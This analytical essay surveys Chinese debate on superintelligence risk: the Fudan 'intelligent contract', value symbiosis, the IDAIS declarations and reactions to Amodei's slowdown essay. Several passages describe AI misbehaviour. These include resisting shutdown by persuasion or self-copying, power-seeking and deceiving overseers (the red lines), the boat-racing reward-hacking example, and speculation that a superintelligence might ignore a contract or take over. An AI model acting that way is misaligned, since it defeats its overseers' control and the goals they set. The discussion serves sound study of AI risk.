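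The Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng and his colleagues have studied superintelligence since at least April 2025, when they released *Superintelligence: Minority Report* at the Shanghai Forum. By their own account, the report argued that superintelligence was moving from imagination to reality and discussed technical and philosophical responses at length, but only sketched an ethical one.

That September, Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reviewed four technical proposals:

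- **Scientist AI**, Yoshua Bengio's plan for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. Yang says that many consider it too idealistic.
- **Superalignment**, which has a good logical basis but requires the weak to defeat the strong.
- **Bad data**, in which people feed a model AI-generated text until its abilities collapse. This would slow superintelligence down, but it is controversial.
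- **Distillation**, in which people use a form of data compression to weaken the system.

The last two would presumably have to happen before the system could prevent them. Yang also mentions the "Gödel bomb", a philosophical thought experiment that its proposer has abandoned.

Yang instead proposes that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends, a phrase that recalls Kant. If people ordered it to shut down, it would do so by itself, without talking them out of the order or copying itself to survive. People would want this behaviour, but the standard argument for existential risk is that nobody knows how to produce it. The principle might not even require obedience, since a system that ran a country's hospitals could reason that it served humans as ends by staying on.

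### Is superintelligence more than a stronger tool?

In its 2026 report, the Fudan group rejects the view of AI as a tool, as Yang and Li do in the companion volume on Tencent's slogan. The group argues that most assessments treat a risk as an outside event. An assessor identifies it, estimates its probability and severity, and chooses a remedy. The group thinks this method fails for superintelligence, because AI changes the people who use it and nobody can calculate the result in advance. In the Chinese edition, it separates "empirical" risks, such as misinformation, misuse and deception, from "ontological" ones, which alter how people exist.

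Yang and colleagues borrow an image from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described people as living inside shared spheres. A couple or a mother and child form a "bubble", a nation forms a "globe", and modern society is a "foam" of people who are connected but isolated. Yang and colleagues call the dangers that grow inside these spheres "spherical risks". They give the example of a 36-year-old American who became attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and killed himself two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues see the relationship as a distorted bubble, in which a man with emotional needs was attached to a chatbot that had neither consciousness nor any ability to take responsibility.

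The case is a reason to worry about chatbots, but it is weak evidence for their larger claim that superintelligence will differ fundamentally from earlier AI because it will have experiences and purposes of its own. Gemini, as they describe it, has neither. A regulator could also use the ordinary method they reject, by counting how often conversations lead to self-harm and testing whether a safeguard reduces the number.

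They are more persuasive about timing. They retell an ancient story in which the physician Bian Que warns a duke that he has a disease, first in his skin, then in his muscles, then in his stomach. The duke ignores him until the disease reaches the bone marrow and is incurable. The moral is to treat a danger while it is small, which is a good answer to anyone who would wait to address loss of control until it looks likely. Their own scheme doesn't quite follow this moral, because it reserves legal action for dangers at the last stage.

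### How would a contract with a machine work?

The group begins with Thomas Hobbes's argument that people escape a war of all against all by giving up some of their freedom to a sovereign. They fear that superintelligent systems controlled by technology giants could become a new sovereign. They also reject the "smart contracts" used with digital currencies. These programs carry out their terms automatically and can't judge whether the result is fair. The group proposes an "intelligent contract" that people and machines would keep revising.

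Suppose that a home robot hears someone collapse behind a locked door. One rule tells it to enter and save the person, and another forbids it to enter because of privacy. Yang and colleagues use this conflict themselves, and their system would handle it as follows:

1. **Monitoring.** One part of the system watches for situations that its existing rules may not cover.
2. **Measuring "friction".** It compares its own errors in predicting the incoming data with those of an ideal model. If *L* is its error on each word and *B* is the ideal model's error, the friction is the sum of *L* − *B*. Above a set threshold, the system calls for a check.
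3. **Isolating the conflict.** A second part labels the contradictory instruction "both", meaning both true and false. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned from this one could justify anything. The label prevents that.
4. **Looking for agreement.** The system tries to prove that the two rules amount to the same thing at a more abstract level.
5. **Asking people.** If it can't, it stops and writes a plain explanation for a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.
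6. **Updating the contract.** The committee's ruling becomes a new rule.

One merit of the design is that the machine reports when its rules don't cover a case. But the person behind the door may die while the committee is meeting. Stopping in an emergency favors privacy by default. The committee's ruling would help the next person if their case was similar enough.

The friction measure is also weak because it detects surprise rather than moral problems. An unusual dialect could score higher than a familiar form of cruelty. If the ideal model's error is the lowest possible, the difference can't be negative, so the total never falls and a long, harmless conversation could set off the alarm. The group wants the system to catch more than 90 percent of conflicts and proposes to extend it worldwide within three years, but offers no test results.

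### Why would a superintelligence keep its side?

A home robot would follow the contract because its makers had programmed it to, but a superintelligence might be able to refuse. Yang and colleagues answer that whenever the parties revise the contract, the superintelligence's vote must count as much as that of a person who has refused all AI enhancement. If the votes were unequal, they argue, the contract would become a command. Commands depend on force, and people would have far less of it than the machine, so the machine would have no reason to obey.

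That is a good argument against relying on commands, but it doesn't show that the machine would keep a contract. A party that can ignore an order can usually ignore a vote too. The group itself says that countries that made agreements out of necessity may leave them once they become strong. It calls its own contract "positive", meaning that the parties would make it for the sake of a better life, but doesn't explain why a superintelligence would need people for that.

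Counting the votes would be difficult too. If one superintelligence had one vote among billions, it would always lose and gain little from taking part. If it could copy itself and each copy had a vote, people would soon be in the minority. Equal voting also contradicts another part of the plan, which gives the human committee the final decision on any conflict the machine can't resolve.

Their description of "Ethicist AI", a system that would arbitrate disputes, contains a more promising idea. The system would look for a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A selfish machine would have a reason to keep to such an arrangement. However, the terms would depend on what each side could take without an agreement, so if the machine could take nearly everything, a stable arrangement might leave people with very little.

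In its conclusion, the group acknowledges the basic problem that people might cage a superintelligence and find the cage open, or sign a contract with it and find every line "open to reinterpretation". They reply that a contract is valuable because the parties can revise it. This is true when the parties need each other, but the option to revise gives a much stronger party no reason to renegotiate.

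### From alignment to "value symbiosis"

Some Chinese philosophers have tried to supply that missing reason by proposing that people and machines depend on each other. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Xia Yonghong, who teaches at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus, proposes replacing value alignment with "value symbiosis" once machines become superintelligent. He argues that today's AI causes trouble because it is too stupid to understand what people leave unsaid. For example, a machine asked for water might flood the house. He thinks a machine could understand such things only if it had a vulnerable body and needs of its own, but it would then develop its own values, which might be hostile to ours.

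He suggests two principles. Under mutual benefit, people and machines would occupy different niches and need each other's skills. Machines might live in deserts, for example, and rely on people for electricity. Under mutual recognition, each would respect the other's values for their own sake, which would require machines capable of something like empathy.

The first principle works only if the machines stay dependent on people. Xia says people mustn't let a superintelligence control the production of every resource or become more general than humans. But a system that surpasses people in nearly every field could presumably learn to run a power station, so his condition comes close to forbidding superintelligence. It would also be safer not to build machines with their own survival needs, especially since current language models often understand unspoken intentions without having bodies.

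Xia describes a spiral in which solving one problem with AI creates the next, and thinks people might degenerate or become obsolete even if symbiosis succeeds. He thinks the two approaches suit different kinds of AI, so he doesn't choose between them. He also doesn't say whether people should stop the spiral by halting innovation or accept it and manage the risks as they appear.

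## Where do Chinese and Western arguments about catastrophic AI risk agree and differ?

Chinese and Western scientists have signed the same warnings that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so opinion doesn't divide neatly by country. Governments and companies disagree more, especially over who should control the most powerful systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Most of the Chinese officials, newspapers and experts who responded attacked his plan to preserve America's lead and said little about slowing down.

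### Warnings that both sides signed

Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern about AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. By 2023, prominent Chinese figures were signing international statements on extinction risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Zeng Yi signed the 2023 open letters. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, has a reason to collect encouraging Chinese statements, though it is easy to check who signed the letters.

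The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced the most detailed joint texts. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, started the series in 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists have met five times:

- **Oxford, October 2023.** They asked governments to prevent the worst outcomes from malicious or careless actors and to "rein in reckless competition", as quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.
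- **Beijing, March 2024.** They warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. Their red lines forbid an AI system to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its overseers about these abilities.
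- **Venice, 2024.** They said that either loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, as Futurism reported.
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** They called for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.
- **London, 2026.** They predicted that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They thought biological misuse was not far behind, and named loss of control among the broader challenges ahead.

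The London text, like CAICT's ranking, puts loss of control below more immediate dangers. The scientists had good reason for this order, since models were quickly getting better at hacking. They also described cyberattacks as a warning of what could follow.

Yao's participation is the best documented. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory at Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists him as one at Shanghai. Tsinghua confirms that he took part in London. Zhang Ya-Qin signed in Shanghai and London. The series is therefore good evidence of what some very senior Chinese academics think, but the same few people signed repeatedly.

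Company leaders took part in at least one of the meetings, in Beijing, where the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and to executives including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials responded with enthusiasm. That account comes from the organizers' side, and enthusiasm does not commit the officials to enforcing the red lines.

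The statement of 22 October 2025 went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The organizer's newsletter, Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, also names Zhang Peng, an executive at Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, as a signatory.

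The Future of Life Institute later checked eight AI developers for signatories. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists Zhang Peng as the only chief executive among them who signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of their leaders had. The institute found no signatories from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

Zhang Peng's signature is surprising because three weeks earlier he had called superintelligence too vague to put a date on. It is also in some tension with Z.ai's "Touch High" plan of July 2026, which includes AI that trains itself. AGI and superintelligence are different goals, so he could consistently want the first and oppose the second, but a company that achieved full self-training might find it hard to stop at AGI. His signature doesn't bind Z.ai, and the company's research plans are better evidence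 of what it will do.

### Bad goals and bad users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a shared account of the dangers. China nominated a member of its advisory panel, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers. The panel gave only technical feedback, so its members' governments didn't necessarily agree with the text. Bengio and colleagues narrowed this edition to risks from the most capable systems and dropped topics covered in 2025, such as bias, privacy and copyright.

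TC260's Framework 3.0 covers many more risks, but it also includes the dangers that worry Western safety researchers, as Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, pointed out in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express. The two documents therefore differ more on which other risks to include than on whether people could lose control of AI.

Chinese and Western arguments differ most clearly over political content. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI the day after Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published his. Chen warned that "hostile forces" could use the technology against China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Bengio and colleagues also discuss AI-generated manipulation, but they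 don't aim to protect a ruling party's ideology.

Chen also feared that some countries could now find software flaws at scale and attack China's infrastructure. Amodei thought that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. In these passages, both men worry about who uses AI, each with the other's country in mind, and neither argument requires a machine to have goals of its own.

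Amodei worries about that too, and predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months. Some Chinese engineers describe the flaw behind such fears in similar terms. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, explains reward hacking with an experiment from 2016, in which OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, trained an agent to play a boat-racing game:

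1. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race, but they rewarded it for points.
2. The agent found three targets in a lagoon that it could hit repeatedly by going round in a circle.
3. It scored more than human players without ever finishing.

In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team, writing about coding agents, called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". This supports the step in the standard argument where training gives a system a goal that nobody wanted, but not the later steps, where the system resists correction and succeeds. Many engineers who accept the team's conclusion wouldn't expect reward hacking to end in extinction.

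Some Western researchers also doubt those later steps. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the international report, and Kapoor helped to write it. They are closer to Gao Wen, who describes AGI as a distant possibility, than to Amodei. Zeng Yi agrees more with Amodei on this question than with many other Americans.

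### How soon AGI might arrive

The signatories in Venice wrote that AI matching or surpassing human intelligence was likely "in the coming decades", and that many experts thought it was imminent. Bengio and colleagues think progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Most Chinese forecasts, including the one by DeepSeek's Chen Deli, fit within these wide ranges.

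Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claims that "the Chinese" don't really believe in superintelligence or in AI that improves itself. The post bases this on China's strategy. It argues that China accepts being a year or two behind in models and hopes to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons, which would make little sense if the leading country's AI were about to improve itself rapidly.

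Some prominent people in China take AGI seriously. Eddie Wu of Alibaba promised superintelligence to his customers, and Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo, warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI could lead to loss of control. Indifference to AGI is more plausible among economic planners. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di describes America as seeking "the singularity", the moment when machines transcend human abilities, while China pursues specialized systems that bring tangible returns. This is one scholar's view, and it leaves out DeepSeek and Z.ai, which say that AGI is their main goal.

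### Development as a form of safety

Many official Chinese texts treat development as part of safety. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, and Jason Si of the Tencent Research Institute wanted a "development law" to escape foreign control of technology. On this view, a country that depends on a rival's chips and models is unsafe even if those models behave well. This concern is reasonable, but it is about national security, and faster development could make a loss of control more likely.

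Amodei makes a similar argument for the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as wanting democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have time to slow down safely. He is more explicit than TC260 about why the lead matters, but both arguments give a country a safety reason to get ahead of its rival, which the two countries can't both do.

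The link between safety and development also appears outside China and the United States. In a foreword to the international report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

### Who should govern?

Chinese diplomats usually say that the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI. MIRI notes that China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN about an international institution for AI. In July 2026, China signed an agreement with 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Fortune (2026) that the organization could be seen as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

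In a document about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". That position is hard to reconcile with the UN's principle that every state has a voice. Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation, but China would join under rules that democracies had largely written. The Shanghai organization has the opposite weakness, because it can do little about the most powerful models unless the United States joins.

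Amodei's proposal and China's binding rules also differ in where oversight begins. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to training and checkpoints that apply when a model shows a dangerous ability. Poe Zhao explains that China's rules apply mainly when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules don't place an independent evaluator in the laboratory.

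The Chinese system has the advantage of already being law. An embedded evaluator could catch a danger earlier, during a model's training, but American law doesn't require one. Neither arrangement would help much if the evaluator or regulator had no power to stop the company.

### Open-weight release

Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" (开源开放) at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026. Many newspapers took this as support for open-weight models, but ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* cautions that the phrase is a political slogan dating back to 2017 and seems to mean something much broader. Two days after Xi's endorsement, Alibaba announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open, although it had kept Qwen-3.7 closed, so Chinese companies evidently decide case by case.

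On the day of Xi's speech, the Western newsletter Transformer defended such releases in *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. It argued that publishing the weights of a model at Kimi K3's level of ability carried few risks and brought a lagging country large geopolitical benefits. It expected China to become more cautious once its models were dangerous. But it thought Kimi K3 probably had no dangerous cyber abilities. Six days later, the British and American tests cast doubt on that.

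The prediction of more caution has turned out partly right. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and Moonshot weakened its next model's hacking skills, but neither gave up open release. Concordia AI judged in late October that China's new export controls would not end open-weight releases. Poe Zhao points out that the domestic rules also have a gap, because publishing weights alone may not count as offering a service to the public.

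Supporters of openness in both countries often argue that it prevents the concentration of power. A DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap so that a few companies can't keep it for themselves. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Both have a point about concentration, but criminals can also use a model that is open to everyone, and neither remark deals with that problem.

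### How Chinese commentators received the call to slow down

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out at the end of July 2026, according to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", followed on 12 September. The host and guest of the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* conflate the two, but the Chinese officials and newspapers in the table below were responding to the essay, so their remarks are weak evidence of what they thought of the July letter.

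In the essay, Amodei wanted developers to slow down under outside supervision. He also wanted Washington to restrict chip sales to China, prevent the theft of model weights and stop distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his hope that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

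| Who responded | Main objection | View of the danger itself |
|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry (KPBS) | "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" disrupt global governance | All parties should work together on AI |
| Global Times editorial (The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*) | A "Cold War playbook" | Excluding China raises the risk of losing control |
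| China Daily (Trivium China Podcast) | A "self-serving bid for profit" | None reported |
| Xiang Ligang, technology commentator (Global Times) | Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down | Wants risk assessment and a basic consensus on safety |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University (Global Times) | Amodei is protecting Anthropic from open Chinese rivals | None reported |
| Liu Shaoshan, robotics researcher in Shenzhen (Global Times) | Companies gain when people think AI is powerful and dangerous | Long-term risks are serious, and humans must keep ultimate control |

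These critics mostly saw an attempt to hold China back, and the essay did contain one. Xiang makes the best objection, which is that a government has little reason to help a rival slow down safely if the rival openly plans to use the time to move further ahead. Xiao and China Daily instead discuss Amodei's motives. He may well profit from his proposals, but that isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

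Liu Shaoshan and the Global Times editorial both accept that people could lose control of AI. Liu, who had once worked with Amodei, doubted the motives of companies that warn about AI but still thought the warnings deserved attention. The editorial cited the risk of losing control as a reason to include China. It may have done so only for effect, but if the newspaper considered the danger American propaganda, it would probably have said so.

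Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium says that a Chinese diplomatic statement rejected a coordinated slowdown, but Poe Zhao thinks the foreign ministry was answering Amodei's framing and took no position on any way of pacing AI. Guo's quoted words fit Zhao's reading better because they don't mention a slowdown or a pause. He didn't welcome a slowdown either, though, so his silence doesn't imply consent.

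KPBS and the Global Times quote no response from a Chinese AI developer. The closest to one is a personal blog post that Liu Shengyu published on 13 September, after DeepSeek released a new model. Liu wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control AGI, and compared that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Irene Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that the post spread widely and that DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked him to remove it.

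Liu writes the low-level code that makes AI run fast on chips, and he expects AI to match him within six months to a year. He stays in the race because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. A coordinated slowdown is meant to solve this problem. Liu accepts that the race is destructive, but he doesn't trust the person who proposed to slow it.

The October 2025 statement is a clearer test because its signatories called for a ban on superintelligence but not for containing China. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Peng signed it. They aren't typical, and signing didn't require them to give anything up, but their signatures suggest that at least some influential people in China would support strict limits that applied to everyone.

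Western critics raised many of the same objections. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accused Amodei of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and both end up less safe. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead America would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is enough, the restrictions on China would continue and America would never slow down.

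Others rejected the slowdown for different reasons. President Trump called the campaign for it a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, thought nobody could measure the frontier well enough to pace it, though he preferred pacing to a pause. Given Trump's opposition, Amodei's essay can't be treated as "the Western view."

### What explains the differences?

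There is good evidence for the role of **state priorities**. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the approval process. He says that most of the testing companies now do for the government concerns political and social content. The Chinese state has therefore slowed AI down for the sake of *anquan* (safety and security), mainly because of concern about what chatbots might say. This makes it hard to argue that Beijing opposes all delay on principle. The focus on content also helps explain why companies know much more about content tests than about loss of control.

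Chip controls are a good explanation for the hostile reaction to Amodei, because his critics cite them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. The quarrel predates Amodei's essay. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, former White House official Julian Gewirtz describes Beijing's early coolness towards safety talks and its anger over export controls.

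But the controls can't fully explain the Chinese emphasis on development. Washington imposed its broad restrictions on AI chips in October 2022. By then the Chinese government had already promised both rapid growth and "controllable" AI, and Tencent had said that fear of extinction shouldn't delay progress. The restrictions presumably strengthened an existing preference and gave its supporters a better argument.

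Market position best explains why Chinese developers release open-weight models. They were behind, and free models won them users abroad. About 70 percent of derivative models on Hugging Face use a Chinese base, according to Schaefer's podcast. Companies also became more careful as their models got better at hacking, which one would expect if they had released models openly because they had little to lose while they were behind. Alibaba's switch from a closed model to an open one is an exception to this pattern.

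Commercial pressure is less helpful for explaining attitudes to a slowdown, because a shortage of money could either speed a company up or slow it down. Poe Zhao points out that a company that has to show investors growth will release products faster, while one that can't afford enough computing power may have to postpone training.

**Philosophical tradition** is the least supported explanation for the differences. Zhao Tingyang used the old idea of *tianxia* to argue for a new world politics, and Xia Yonghong's "value symbiosis" differs from the usual Western approach. But Liu, Gao and their co-authors took much of their 2021 argument from Bostrom, and the Fudan group based its contract on Hobbes. Yao also signed the same text as Bengio and Russell on five occasions, which would probably have been harder if an ancient tradition shaped how Chinese scientists see the danger.

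Irene Zhang offers a more recent cultural explanation. She thinks political analysts in Beijing inherited a conspiratorial outlook from the Maoist decades, so they look for the interests behind an American warning and miss how sincerely people like Amodei believe it. A Chinese acquaintance who worked closely with AI researchers was baffled when she told him that Amodei's support for export controls followed from his belief in democracy. Her account fits the remarks by Xiao and China Daily, but it rests largely on her own reading and conversations. It also doesn't explain why Palihapitiya, who had no Maoist education, assumed the same selfish motives.

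## How reliable is the evidence about what Chinese institutions believe?

The public record shows fairly well what particular people at Chinese institutions have written about AGI, but it shows much less about whether their employers agree. Foreign readers mostly see the part of that record that someone chose to translate. Surveys add little, because few have covered catastrophe and those that did lacked representative samples.

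### What each kind of source can show

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese reports and WeChat articles | The author's argument, and what an institution is willing to publish | Whether managers agree, or have even read it |
| Executives' speeches | What a company wants customers, investors or officials to hear | Private fears |
| Journal papers | What the authors think and which foreign work they know | Government policy |
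| Standards and frameworks | What the state may ask companies to test | The view of any one company that took part |
| Translations | The wording, if the translator links to the original | How typical the text is |
| Trackers | Changes over time at many institutions | Anything outside the tracker's subject |

A title can mislead readers about a text's status. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) sounds like legislation, but its subtitle is "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", and the Chinese text came from a law school institute's WeChat account. The translation's sourcing is otherwise exemplary. It names the editor and the translation agency, and it links to both the original and an archived copy, which is useful because people can delete WeChat articles.

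Journal papers and scholars' drafts may also have little effect on government policy. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that Chinese academics were debating AI governance intensely while the government had become more cautious, and that much of the debate seemed to have limited influence on policy.

### The English-language trackers

Jeffrey Ding lets readers of his newsletter, ChinAI, vote on which Chinese text he translates next. In 2026 he acknowledged in the newsletter that he had read only half of a CAICT report. He also withdrew his earlier claim that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed, because he had missed its tests of coding models. Anyone who relied on the earlier issue would have repeated the mistake.

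The China AI Bulletin covers chips and trade restrictions as well as safety. According to Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, it appears fortnightly and draws on government filings, standards, laboratory releases and industry news. The forum is an American non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks, so it has some reason to look for common ground.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment write longer studies of particular institutions. Singer and colleagues, who studied CnAISDA, noted that little had been published about it, which makes their study valuable but hard for outsiders to check.

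Reading lists are a step further removed from the evidence. The *China x AI Reference List* (2025) describes its compilers as non-Chinese volunteers with backgrounds in China studies who spent several hours collecting and checking items. The list is a reasonable place to start, but inclusion doesn't mean that anyone has verified a text's claims.

### How Concordia AI counts safety papers

Concordia AI's figures are the usual source for claims that Chinese safety research is growing. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, explain how the consultancy produced them:

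1. It collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially.
2. It kept only research on frontier models, mainly large models and AI for scientific research.
3. It sorted the papers by subject. The subjects include alignment, resistance to attack, the testing and interpretation of models, and broader dangers such as deepfakes and scientific misuse.
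4. It treated the last two or three authors of each paper as "anchor" authors, who had probably guided the work.
5. It called a research group "key" if at least one member had anchored three or more papers.

By this count, Chinese researchers published nearly 15 papers a month in the last six months of the period, up from about six a month in the previous seven months. Concordia AI identified 11 key groups, compared with 13 in October 2023, when its test was much less strict.

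The growth in Chinese safety papers is probably real, but it doesn't show that researchers are more worried. A researcher who switched from studying attacks on small models to attacks on large ones would add to the count without having become more worried. Some of the papers are about watermarks and deepfake detection, which have little to do with loss of control. A better measure would be the share of all Chinese papers on large models that are about safety.

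"Chinese" is also a broad label in this list. One of the key groups belongs to Microsoft Research Asia, and the ByteDance researchers whose work qualified were based in the United States. The list is therefore more useful for finding collaborators than for learning what Chinese companies believe.

Concordia AI discloses that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says none of this work was related to the report. As a consultancy, it still has a reason to be polite about possible clients, but it was fairly blunt here, calling companies' internal ethics practices "largely a black box". Ant Group claimed that nearly 20 percent of the technical staff on its large-model team worked on ethics, but Zhou and colleagues warned that this was difficult to verify. Concordia AI released a new edition of the report in July 2026, so the 2024 figures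 are an outdated measure of how much research China produces.

### What distorts the picture

Translators tend to choose striking texts. One example available in English is Wang Huanchao's memorably titled essay calling value alignment a pseudo-concept. A reader who knew only that essay might think the Tencent Research Institute (TRI) rejected alignment, but its dean and another researcher there had recommended it in less striking publications.

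Whether a Chinese text seems to be about AGI can also depend on who translated it. In one document, CSET translated 通用人工智能 as "general purpose AI" because it thinks Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. That may be right for most policy documents, but it would be wrong for Z.ai's "Touch High" plan.

Institutions also address foreign and domestic readers differently. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". CnAISDA launched in Paris and had no Chinese-language website as of autumn 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The document therefore shows what prominent Chinese experts were willing to tell foreigners, but it doesn't show that they were making the same case to officials at home.

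Chinese authors avoid politically sensitive claims, so when they don't mention a risk, readers can't always tell whether they worry about it. Alex Colville of the China Media Project notes that Benjamin Hilton, who writes about AI safety, counts AI's usefulness to authoritarian regimes among its catastrophic risks. A researcher at a Chinese institute could hardly say this about the Communist Party. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites a study that found Chinese standards take the opposite approach, treating departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk. Chinese reports don't mention the risk Hilton describes, but their authors may still worry about it.

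Companies and newspapers publish outsiders' views without adopting them. Yang and Li's book about Tencent's slogan, for example, carries a note that its views aren't TRI's. China Daily printed a similar disclaimer above its excerpts from Zeng Yi's interview on superintelligence. Someone who quotes a passage elsewhere can easily leave out the disclaimer.

CAICT doesn't name the models in most of its test results. For example, it reported in November 2025 that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model" rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it. Concordia AI's monitor is more useful in this respect because it tracks models from 15 leading developers and names companies such as DeepSeek, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform*.

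### Surveys of students and the public

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers about catastrophic risk. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* instead discusses individuals such as Huang Tiejun. In a 2015 article about a "superbrain", Huang, who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Scientists who publish such articles are unlikely to be typical of their profession.

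There is slightly more evidence about students and the public. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) describes an online questionnaire on the 2023 letter calling for a pause, run by two research centres led by Zeng Yi. Zhou and colleagues discuss a poll by *The Paper*, a state-backed news outlet. Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed students at China's two leading universities for the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* and the South China Morning Post (2026) report on more general questions asked by the accounting firm KPMG and University College London.

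| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's centres, April 2023 | People who filled in an online questionnaire | Do you support the pause? | 27.4% did |
| *The Paper*, March 2024 | A sample with more than two-thirds under 35 | Might AI's continued development lead to loss of control? | 63% agreed |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University | Will AI do more good than harm to society? | 80% expected more good |
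| KPMG, 2025 | People in 47 countries | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 69% in China said yes |
| University College London, 2026 | People in China | Will AI make it harder to find a job? | Fewer than 10% were worried |

(The questions are paraphrases.) The results suggest optimism, but they can't show how many people fear extinction. Zhou and colleagues complain that *The Paper* didn't make clear what "loss of control" meant, so a respondent could have been thinking of a driverless car. Its survey also didn't ask people to weigh that danger against AI's benefits. In the London survey, 96 percent of respondents in China said they used AI at work every week, so the sample probably included few farmers or cleaners.

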